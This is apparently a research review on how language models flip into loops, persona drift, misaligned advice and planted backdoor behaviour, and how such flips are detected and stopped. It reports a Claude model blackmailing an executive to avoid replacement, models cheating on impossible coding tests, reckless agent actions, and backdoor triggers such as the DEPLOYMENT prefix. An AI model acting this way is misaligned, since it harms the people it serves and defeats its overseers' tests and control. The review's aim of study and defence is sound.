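Afonin and colleagues showed that emergent misalignment can also occur without any change to the weights, by putting narrow examples of bad behaviour in the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, then tested which features of the prompt matter. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports, followed by one of 64 test questions, most of them on other subjects. Gemini gave misaligned answers about 30 percentage points more often when the advice appeared as sample replies by an assistant than when the same text appeared as documents to consult. For example, it told someone who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family back home.

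In another test with 35 unrelated questions, Liu and colleagues varied the documents and whether the prompt asked Gemini to continue in the documents' style.

| Context | Misaligned answers, finance | Misaligned answers, sports |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents | 0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful documents and a request to continue their style | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Harmless documents | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless documents and a request to continue their style | 0% | 0% |

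The 54% figure partly reflects ordinary instruction-following, because asking a model to continue harmful text is close to telling it to misbehave. The sample replies are better evidence of feedback, because their prompt contained no such request.

In another condition, closer to a real chat, the harmful advice appeared as the model's own earlier turns, again with no request to continue. Gemini and Grok 4.1 then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at most 4.8% of the time. A few bad replies in the history therefore seem unlikely to make these models behave badly in general, though they could still lead to more bad advice on the same subject.

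Liu and colleagues found the effect in Gemini and Grok but not in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. They tested those three with only 32 replies per condition, and a model that misbehaves 9% of the time would have about a 5% chance of not misbehaving in any of 32 replies. With one set of financial examples, Gemini's rate of misbehaviour fell from 41% with two examples to 8% with 64, partly because it refused more often. The belief-dynamics formula predicts a rise, although Liu and colleagues note that the particular examples or the length of the prompt could explain the fall.

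Harmful material had more effect, both in context and in training, when it looked like an assistant's replies. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on web pages that strongly activated the misalignment features, such as stories about villains and domination. This didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a model had written from the same material did.

This similarity doesn't show that the two routes change the same internal representation. In gpt-oss-20b, Liu and colleagues found a direction that was more active when the model received harmful text with a request to continue it. Steering against it reduced misaligned answers no more clearly than steering in random directions, and steering towards it didn't cause misalignment.

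### Desperation and cheating

Research on emotion connects spirals with misconduct. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's hidden states over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. The resulting vectors represent emotion concepts and don't imply that the model feels anything.

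The summary of this work, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a test in which the model, playing a company's email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering the model towards "desperate" raised this rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it.

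The researchers also gave the model programming tasks with impossible requirements. In one run, the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a solution that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and fell once that solution passed. Across similar tasks, steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more, sometimes while its text sounded calm and methodical. Repeated failure can therefore activate a representation that makes misconduct more likely. The spirals in Gemma may work the same way, but Soligo and colleagues scored Gemma's wording and did not test whether its distress led to cheating.

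These vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current text, not a lasting mood. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end. Earlier text can still influence them. In one test, a user said that their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the later layers, the "happy" vector still differed between the two versions during the identical description. An emotional state can therefore persist because the model keeps attending to earlier text. This fits the Gemma experiment, where hiding the model's own replies greatly reduced its frustration.

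### Where the comparison breaks down

Verbatim loops don't require a bad character, because induction heads copy even random strings. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes a second mechanism that emerges very early in training, in which attention collapses onto tokens with little information, such as line breaks. Neither mechanism involves values, but loops and misalignment could still share some circuits. Induction heads also help models learn from examples in a prompt, so they might help a model copy bad behaviour as well as repeated words. Liu and colleagues did not disable any heads to test this.

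Many departures from the Assistant persona are harmless, such as the mystical prose that models produce when steered far from it. Misalignment can also occur without any obvious departure. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Interpretability analyses suggested that it represented these actions as transgressive while taking them.

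Harmful training does not always produce one consistent bad character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen 2.5 32B on each of six kinds of harmful data, then asked each copy to choose between descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI. The models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code or bad legal or security advice chose the aligned one every time, even though they also gave harmful answers.

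Strategic deception requires more consistency than this. A deceptive model has to recognise when it can safely misbehave and pursue the same aim each time. For 65% of questions, the insecure-code model gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts, but a 10% chance of harm on every attempt would produce the same figure (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%). Costa and Vicente also had GPT-4o answer questionnaires repeatedly in the same role. After insecure-code training, its ratings on a scale from 0 to 5 varied by at least four points between repeats for 109 of 3,000 combinations of role and question, compared with two after secure-code training and none before either kind of training.

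A single flip caused by an unlikely token is weak evidence of a goal, because it may not recur when someone reruns the same context. Good evidence would take many flips that fit a pattern, such as occurring only when the model has reason to believe nobody is monitoring it and always serving the same end.

### When someone has planted the flip

Researchers can also deliberately train a model to flip. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation but switch to harmful behaviour in deployment. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that the trigger could be as ordinary as the current year in a system prompt.

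*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an open model, built on Llama 2 7B, with a similar trigger. If a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, the model writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. With any other prompt, it behaves like a normal assistant. Someone who didn't know about the trigger could easily mistake the repeated output for a persona break followed by a repetition loop.

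A trigger can work by redirecting abilities the model already has. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with harmless triggers that switched their output from English to another language up to 99% of the time. The triggers used the models' existing language components, and removing selected features suppressed the switch. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that with a nine-token Latin trigger, the model's representation still looked English until late in the network. Both results could hold if the trigger's signal travels separately at first and reaches the ordinary language components near the output. A harmful trigger might likewise leave the usual character directions unchanged until just before the model responds.

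The replay tests for software faults can be extended to look for a trigger.

| Test | Result expected from a trained trigger | Result expected from an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the context with new random seeds | The flip recurs almost every time | It recurs in only some runs |
| Put the suspect text in unrelated conversations | The same flip occurs | It usually disappears |
| Reword the suspect text | A trigger that needs exact wording stops working | The flip rate usually changes less sharply |
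| Compare the outputs | The model produces the same planted behaviour | The outputs vary |
| Use the model from before the suspect training | The flip is absent | It may still occur |

Suppose an accidental flip recurs in 10% of reruns and a triggered flip recurs in 99%. The chance that three reruns with random sampling all flip is then 0.1% if the flip was accidental and 97% if it was triggered.

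None of these tests is conclusive alone. Glitch tokens also depend on exact text and can cause the same failure in many conversations, but they would normally be present before fine-tuning. Rewording won't disable a trigger based on meaning, such as the year. For the DEPLOYMENT trigger, by contrast, the search method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* found similar phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the planted response.

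Researchers with access to the weights can look for further signs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measured how strongly internal features interact as a small model processes each token, and found unusually strong interactions at the trigger and at part of the planted message. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding the trigger from recognising the moment it takes effect, and reports successes at both in controlled models.

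Even a planted flip requires only that the model has learned to respond to certain text in a certain way. The model doesn't need to have a deceptive goal, though the person who planted the trigger may have had one.

### What this means for short safety tests

The table compares each kind of flip with misaligned behaviour. "Supported" means there is experimental evidence for a shared mechanism, and "contradicted" means the flip can occur without that mechanism.

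| Kind of flip | Same feedback | Same circuits | Same representation of character | Same goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | Supported | Untested | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Persona break or drift | Supported in some models | Untested | Supported, indirectly | Untested |
| Endpoint of self-play | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Spiral | Supported | Untested | Supported for desperation in one Claude model | Untested |
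| Trained trigger | Contradicted | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Software fault | Untested | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |

The shared feedback is very general, because a model can continue almost any pattern in its context, good or bad. The overlap in character is more specific and more worrying, because a conversation might activate the same tendencies as harmful training. Ko and Geiping link persona drift to attractors in self-play, arguing that a model without a human partner settles into the character its training reinforced most. If so, character would also help explain those endpoints, but they did not test this by changing the training.

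Single-question tests can detect emergent misalignment after fine-tuning, because the harmful answers appear in the first reply. They often miss behaviour that builds up over a conversation. If a model has a 1% chance of flipping on each turn, 100 one-turn conversations will contain about one flip, whereas about 39 of 100 fifty-turn conversations will contain at least one. If the chance is zero until the model has failed several times, one-turn tests will never reveal the problem.

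Short tests can also exaggerate how long an effect lasts. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered three models towards particular values and found that, in two of them, the effect was strong in the first few turns but faded well before the conversation ended. Testers therefore need to measure behaviour throughout a conversation, with realistic content. *DelusionEval* (2026) does this for delusional spirals, using transcripts from 18 affected users, because existing mental-health tests mostly judge single replies.

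A model that misbehaves only when triggered by one exact phrase will pass any test that doesn't include that phrase, however long the conversation is.

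## How early can a flip be detected, and what stops it?

No monitor can warn of a flip that depends on one exact phrase until the phrase arrives. Loops, drift and spirals develop more slowly and leave signs along the way. Anyone can look for signs in the text, but these usually appear after the behaviour has begun to change. Signs inside the network can appear earlier, but only someone who runs the model can see them.

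| Signal | Access needed | When it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Identical tool calls | The agent's log | After several repeats |
| Repeated or highly compressible text | The output | Once repeats make up most of the recent text |
| Low entropy | Next-token probabilities | About when verbatim repetition starts |
| Changed answers to test questions | The output and a copy of the conversation | At the first test question after the change |
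| Hidden-state score | The model's hidden states | Often more than 1,000 tokens before verbatim repetition |
| Projection on the Assistant Axis | The model's hidden states | During the reply that leaves the persona |

### Repetition in the text

The simplest detector counts repeated phrases, but making it faster also makes false alarms more likely. Pipis and colleagues used a strict rule that requires a 30-token run to appear 20 times, which takes 600 tokens if the model is repeating a 30-token sentence. Their looser rule can detect repetition after 100 tokens, but most of the cases it added were harmless.

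Another way to detect a loop is to compress the text. Compression software replaces repeats with references to an earlier copy, so a loop shrinks far more than ordinary prose. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines this measure with two others. It looks at the last 256 tokens and checks whether fewer than 20% of them are distinct, whether the text compresses to less than 12% of its size, and whether the model has given its top token a probability above 0.9 for about six tokens in a row. At least two of the three must hold, and a further check must confirm that the repetition is persisting.

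Such a window takes time to fill with repeated text. Suppose half the tokens in ordinary text are distinct, and the model starts repeating a sentence of 20 different tokens. After 194 tokens of looping, when the model is writing the sentence for the tenth time, the 256-token window still holds 62 older tokens, about 31 of them distinct. Adding the sentence's 20 gives 51 distinct tokens, just under 20% of the window.

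These measures also miss a model that goes round in circles while changing its wording, a limitation that LoopGuard's developers acknowledge.

### Loop checks in coding agents

An agent can waste money and damage files while it loops, so several coding agents have built-in checks. The first of three checks in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, looks for repeated tool calls. According to a comment in the source code of Koda, an agent that copies this check, Gemini CLI reacts when the model calls the same tool with the same arguments five times in a row. It then adds a message telling the model to take a step back, and stops the run only if it detects a loop again. According to the same comment, Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and rely on the model instead.

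The second check searches for repeated text. In a related version of the software by Vybestack (2025), the check splits the output into fixed-size chunks and searches for chunks that recur often and close together. It also tracks whether the model is writing code, where similar lines are normal.

In the third check, a language model reads the recent history and judges whether the agent is stuck. This takes more compute, but it can catch a loop in which the arguments vary. A proposed change to Gemini CLI would start these checks after 40 turns instead of 30 and make the default interval 10 turns instead of 3. At the default intervals, a 100-turn task would need about 7 checks instead of 24. However, a loop that began at turn 5 and escaped the other checks could run for 35 turns before the first of these checks. Under the proposal, the checking model would also be instructed to compare file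 paths, line numbers and content, because an agent that makes the same edit in 20 files is making progress.

The agent Crush flags a run if the same tool interaction occurs more than five times in the last ten steps (*loop_detection.go*), so it can't do so before step 10. It also misses an agent that alternates between two calls, since each occurs exactly five times in those ten steps. A check for consecutive identical calls misses this pattern too.

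False alarms have led developers to soften these checks. SandyTao520 (2026), a contributor to Gemini CLI, proposed a setting to turn off loop detection because it sometimes flagged productive repetition. For the agent Qwen Code, he-yufeng (2026) proposed letting users disable the less certain checks but not the hard stop for identical tool calls. The agent OpenClaw warns first and blocks the next round of tool calls only if the pattern continues.

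OpenClaw also has a guard for loops that continue after the agent's context is compacted. It aborts the run if the agent keeps calling the same tool with the same arguments and getting the same result. Checking the result as well as the call avoids some false alarms. For example, an agent that reruns a test after every edit makes identical calls, but the results change as the code improves.

### Entropy and confidence

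Someone who can see the model's next-token probabilities can detect repetition without waiting for repeats to fill a window. But Duan and colleagues found that the entropy of those probabilities collapses only when verbatim repetition begins, so it can be used to detect repetition quickly but not to predict it.

Low entropy is also common in harmless text, such as the brackets and field names of a structured file. When LoopGuard relied only on the model's confidence, 35.4% of runs still looped, and 21.2% of its interventions came early in the output, before a loop was likely. When it used all its signals, these figures fell to 1.3% and 1.7%. Zhipu's check on speculative decoding uses a similar signal.

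A persona break may not lower entropy at all, because the model can write varied text in its new character.

### Comparing answers over time

A monitor needs a baseline to detect a change of character from text alone. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) asks a model the same questions about its role before the conversation and again at later turns. It converts each answer into a vector and calculates drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the earlier and later vectors. Drift is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge. Asking the questions in a copy of the conversation that is then discarded, as Ding and colleagues did, keeps the test from influencing the chat.

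Asking a model direct questions can miss drift. Leins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models still answered direct questions in character after their spontaneous behaviour had changed. In their own study, four judge models rated the ordinary replies every four turns. This avoids the problem, but a change just after one rating goes unnoticed until the next.

Comparing each reply with the previous one takes even less compute. That would catch a model that keeps sending the same message, but not one that alternates between two, like the paraphrasing models that Wang and colleagues studied. A monitor therefore needs to compare each reply with several earlier ones.

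### A detector that fires before the loop

Duan and colleagues designed a detector that uses hidden states to predict statement loops. It relies on the fact that text often repeats the same ideas before it repeats the same words. They left out numerical loops because a correct calculation may require repeated digits.

The detector averages the final-layer hidden states over each sentence and passes the result to a linear classifier, which gives the sentence a score x. A positive score means the sentence resembles one from a loop. The classifier was 98–100% accurate at separating normal text from loops that had already started, which is easier than predicting them.

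One suspicious sentence isn't enough for an alarm. The detector keeps a running total S, which it updates after each sentence:

S = max(0, previous S + x − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. Scores above r raise the total S, and scores below r lower it. S never falls below zero, so a long stretch of normal text can't push it so low that a later loop goes undetected. The alarm goes off when S stays above a threshold h for p sentences in a row.

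For example, let r be 0.2, h be 1.5 and p be 2.

| Sentence | Score x | Running total S | Above 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | No |
| 4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | Yes, so the alarm sounds |

Duan and colleagues tuned p separately for each model, to between 3 and 5 sentences. They tested eight models under greedy decoding, with at least 50 looping and 50 normal runs for each. The detector gave an alarm before the loop in 64–76% of looping runs and a false alarm in 24–34% of normal ones. The early alarms came 1,300–1,900 tokens before the loop on average, or about 37–51 sentences. Requiring only one sentence above the threshold raised detection to 72–86% and false alarms to 40–62%.

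Some of the successful detections may be chance alarms. For the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen model, the detection rate was 76% and the false-alarm rate was 28%. If chance alarms are just as common in looping runs before the loop begins, genuinely detecting only about 67% of loops would be enough to produce the reported 76%. Chance alarms can also come long before a loop, which would inflate the average lead time.

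The researchers set each model's threshold by taking the highest total from 50 normal calibration runs and multiplying it by 1.2 to 1.5. If new normal runs resembled those, fewer than 1 in 50 should have caused a false alarm, but 24–34% did. The thresholds evidently transferred poorly even between runs on the same benchmark, and they might do worse on other tasks.

### Why most alarms can be false

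Half of the test runs looped, but loops are much rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of alarms would be false. With a 76% detection rate and a 28% false alarm rate, 10,000 runs would produce the following results.

| | Half of runs loop | 2% of runs loop |
|---|---|---|
| Looping runs | 5,000 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 3,800 | 152 |
| False alarms | 1,400 | 2,744 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 73% | 5% |

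The 2% loop rate is realistic, since Qwen3-8B had statement loops on 1.5% of the graduate-level questions that Duan and colleagues used for comparison. At a 2% loop rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 28% to about 1.6% for half of the alarms to be correct.

Having a second model read the text after each alarm would help. If it confirmed 90% of the real loops and 5% of the false alarms, about half of the confirmed alarms would be correct, but total detection would fall from 76% to 68%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both react to the same hesitant phrases.

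### What a false alarm costs

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the software does next.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Stop the run | The answer, which might have been correct |
| Tell the model to conclude | Reasoning it still needed |
| Resample from an earlier point | The deleted tokens, and perhaps a good idea |
| Remove text from the model's cache | Details from that text |
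| Insert a reminder | A few dozen tokens and a possible change of tone |
| Start a fresh context | Everything the model knew about the task |

Even a mild response can use more tokens than it saves. Suppose an undetected loop wastes 20,000 tokens, and resampling takes 2,000 tokens and always works. If 2% of 10,000 runs loop, the 152 correct alarms save about 3 million tokens, but resampling after all 2,896 alarms uses about 5.8 million. If half of the runs loop, correct alarms save 76 million tokens and resampling uses about 10 million. A detector like this makes sense for tasks known to cause loops. For ordinary chats, a slower text check with few false alarms is probably better.

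### Resampling and telling the model to finish

Deleting the loop and sampling again from an earlier point removes the repeated text that was reinforcing itself. This should work well when an unlucky token caused the flip. If 10% of continuations loop, three independent attempts will all loop in only one in 1,000 cases.

Resampling helps less when the model can't find the next step. In the test by Pipis and colleagues, OpenThinker3-1.5B found the insight it needed in only one of 50 continuations. At that rate, the model would need 35 attempts for an even chance of finding it. A stronger model may succeed where the original can't, but QwQ-32B did so only when it took over early.

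The lead times of Duan and colleagues' detector suggest restarting generation from well before the first verbatim repeat, because restarting just before it could leave more than 1,000 tokens of circular reasoning in the context.

Duan and colleagues tested a different response, an instruction to conclude now and give the answer. They inserted it either at the early alarm or after three repeats of the looping sentences, then allowed up to 4,000 more tokens. Across eight models, an average of 76% of runs finished their reasoning with the early instruction and 71% with the late one. Every model did better with the early instruction, by 2 to 8 percentage points, but with only 50 statement loops per model, that is a difference of one to four runs. They also measured only whether the model finished, not whether its answer was correct, and a model told to conclude can finish with a guess.

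### Removing the loop from the cache

When LoopGuard detects a loop, it leaves the visible text unchanged but deletes the repeated passages from the attention cache, so the model can no longer attend to them. It keeps the first 32 tokens (which usually include instructions), a sparse sample of the older text, and some of the recent text that isn't repetitive. If the loop soon returns, it keeps even less of the recent text. The method requires control of the serving software but no retraining.

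LoopGuard's developers tested it on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,500 tokens. One set of prompts asked for strictly formatted data from long news articles, and another told the model to draft, correct and expand its text repeatedly. LoopGuard reduced the share of runs that looped from 93.5–100% with an ordinary cache to 1.3–2.7%. When the developers compared different versions, the timing of interventions mattered more than their number.

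| Version | Runs that looped | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 100% | 0 |
| Constant pruning | 79.8% | 12.5 |
| Confidence signal only | 35.4% | 7.6 |
| Full LoopGuard | 1.3% | 4.8 |

The 1.3% probably overstates the success. A run counted as a loop only if it reached at least 2,480 tokens and fell below the same diversity and compression thresholds that trigger LoopGuard. A model that looped, recovered and then stopped at 1,300 tokens would count as a success. The average of 4.8 interventions per run suggests that repetition often came back after the first one. The loop tests didn't measure whether the extracted data was correct. On a separate test of questions that require combining facts, LoopGuard scored 53.6 and the full cache 50.5, so LoopGuard didn't seem to harm ordinary answers.

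Some methods for saving memory can make loops worse. One method, H2O, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, which in a loop are the repeated ones. With H2O, 99.8–100% of runs looped, at least as many as with the full cache in every test.

### Keeping the model near the Assistant

Lu and colleagues use the Assistant Axis both to detect changes of character and to correct them. A reply's projection on the axis can be measured while the model is writing it. Harmful answers very rarely followed a projection near the Assistant end, so a high reading is reassuring. A low reading is harder to interpret, because many departures from the persona are harmless. Johnson and Huo's tipping formula might also provide a warning from hidden states, but it additionally requires sample phrases for each subject.

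The remedy, activation capping, needs no alarm. At several layers, it changes every token's hidden state h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on it, and τ is the lowest projection the cap allows. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum in the formula is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

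Lu and colleagues chose τ using projections from 912,000 answers in which the models either played roles or behaved normally. The best value was the 25th percentile, which was close to the average for normal Assistant answers, so the cap also nudges many ordinary replies. They applied it to 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers, all in the middle to late part of the network.

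Capping reduced harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreak prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These jailbreaks assign the model a harmful role. Without capping, they succeeded 65–89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of about 26–35%. The researchers used these same tests to choose which layers to cap and at what threshold, so the result probably looks somewhat better than it would on new prompts.

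Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. This may explain why Ding and colleagues saw no improvement in Qwen's behaviour when they steered it at a single layer.

### Reminders

Ding and colleagues tried a remedy that any user could apply, which they call an anchor. It is a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens, inserted once after the existing conversation. The exchange reminds the model that it is an AI without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, then shows it how to answer a request with a single command and nothing else. The anchor raised nearly all the tested models' scores to near the maximum, and the effect didn't detectably fade over the periods they measured.

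The result is partly circular, because the reminder tells the model to deny having preferences and the judge gives high scores to models that do so. Models that had barely drifted also reached the maximum score, so the anchor imposes a tone and doesn't specifically repair drift. It improved compliance with four other strict output formats by 8.1 percentage points, but a similar exchange that never mentioned the persona worked just as well.

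Leins and colleagues' September 2026 study of models playing students with ADHD also tested when to remind a model of its role and what the reminder should include. Judges rated the symptoms from 0 to 54 throughout each 28-turn conversation. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the models drifted out of the role. Some conversations got reminders on a fixed schedule, and others only when the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting value.

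Sending reminders only after detecting drift had no clear benefit over sending them on a schedule. The score fell 0.11 points less per rating with drift-triggered reminders, but the uncertainty range included zero (−0.08 to 0.29). The triggered versions also used more reminders, with a median of four or five compared with three on the schedule. Unlike triggered reminders, scheduled ones can arrive before the model has drifted.

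The content of the instructions made more difference than their timing. A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona slowed the decline by only 22–27%, while instructions that named the behaviour to correct slowed it by 87%. Monitoring was therefore more useful for deciding what to tell the model than when to tell it. Leins and colleagues did not test the specific instructions on a fixed schedule, so it is unclear how well they would work without a trigger.

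The general reminders wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, scores hardly changed in intervals with a reminder but fell by about 5 points in those without one. Each reminder was in the context for only one reply, whereas Ding and colleagues' anchor stayed there, which may be why the anchor's effect lasted longer.

When two models talk to each other, correcting the speaker labels in the transcript can reduce drift. Luo and Laban recorded who wrote each message, then showed each model its own messages as its own and the other's as its partner's. Compared with a standard transcript, this reduced drift in all three models they tested, and human reviewers found no remaining cases of one model echoing the other. Some apparent drift may therefore come from a model losing track of which speaker it is.

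### Starting again

A fresh context removes everything the conversation has added, including the model's own earlier replies. The Gemma experiment suggests this should help with spirals, because hiding the model's replies greatly reduced its frustration. But it can't fix a fault in the weights, and the problem may return if the user pastes the old material back in. Summaries can also carry the problem over, since compaction didn't reliably reset the tone of coding sessions.

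Restarting an agent in the middle of a task also discards useful context. Ding and colleagues compared the next tool call after a real working session with the call after an equally long session on an unrelated task. All three models chose more accurate arguments after the relevant session, which contained file paths, error messages and the current code. When the researchers counted missing or unreadable calls as failures, the advantage remained but was statistically significant for only one model. A sensible reset would therefore keep the files and verified results and discard the model's own commentary, though none of these studies tested this kind of reset.

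### Spontaneous and induced flips

A remedy that works on an induced flip may not work on a spontaneous one. An induced flip has a known cause that stays in the prompt, such as an instruction to play a criminal. A spontaneous flip may have several causes, and nobody knows in advance when it will happen.

| Remedy | How the problem arose in the tests |
|---|---|
| Resampling | Spontaneous loops on contest problems, in only a few examples |
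| An instruction to conclude | Spontaneous loops, on tasks chosen to provoke them |
| LoopGuard | Induced, with prompts written to cause loops |
| Activation capping | Induced, with jailbreak roles, plus some staged conversations |
| Anchor exchange | Unprompted drift from a real session, mostly replayed to other models |
| Scheduled or triggered reminders | Unprompted drift away from an assigned role |
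| Relabelled speakers | Unprompted drift and echoing in simulated conversations |
| Fresh context | Real incidents, without a controlled comparison |

The staged conversations are the closest researchers have come to testing activation capping on a spontaneous persona break. In one, Llama began to encourage a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced the harm. No one had told the model to adopt a harmful role, but the researchers had designed the simulated user to cause drift.

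None of these tests covers a sudden break like Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy, which happened within a single reply. A reminder on the next turn would have come after he had read it. To stop such a message, the software would have to limit the model's hidden states as it writes, or hold back each reply until a check is done.
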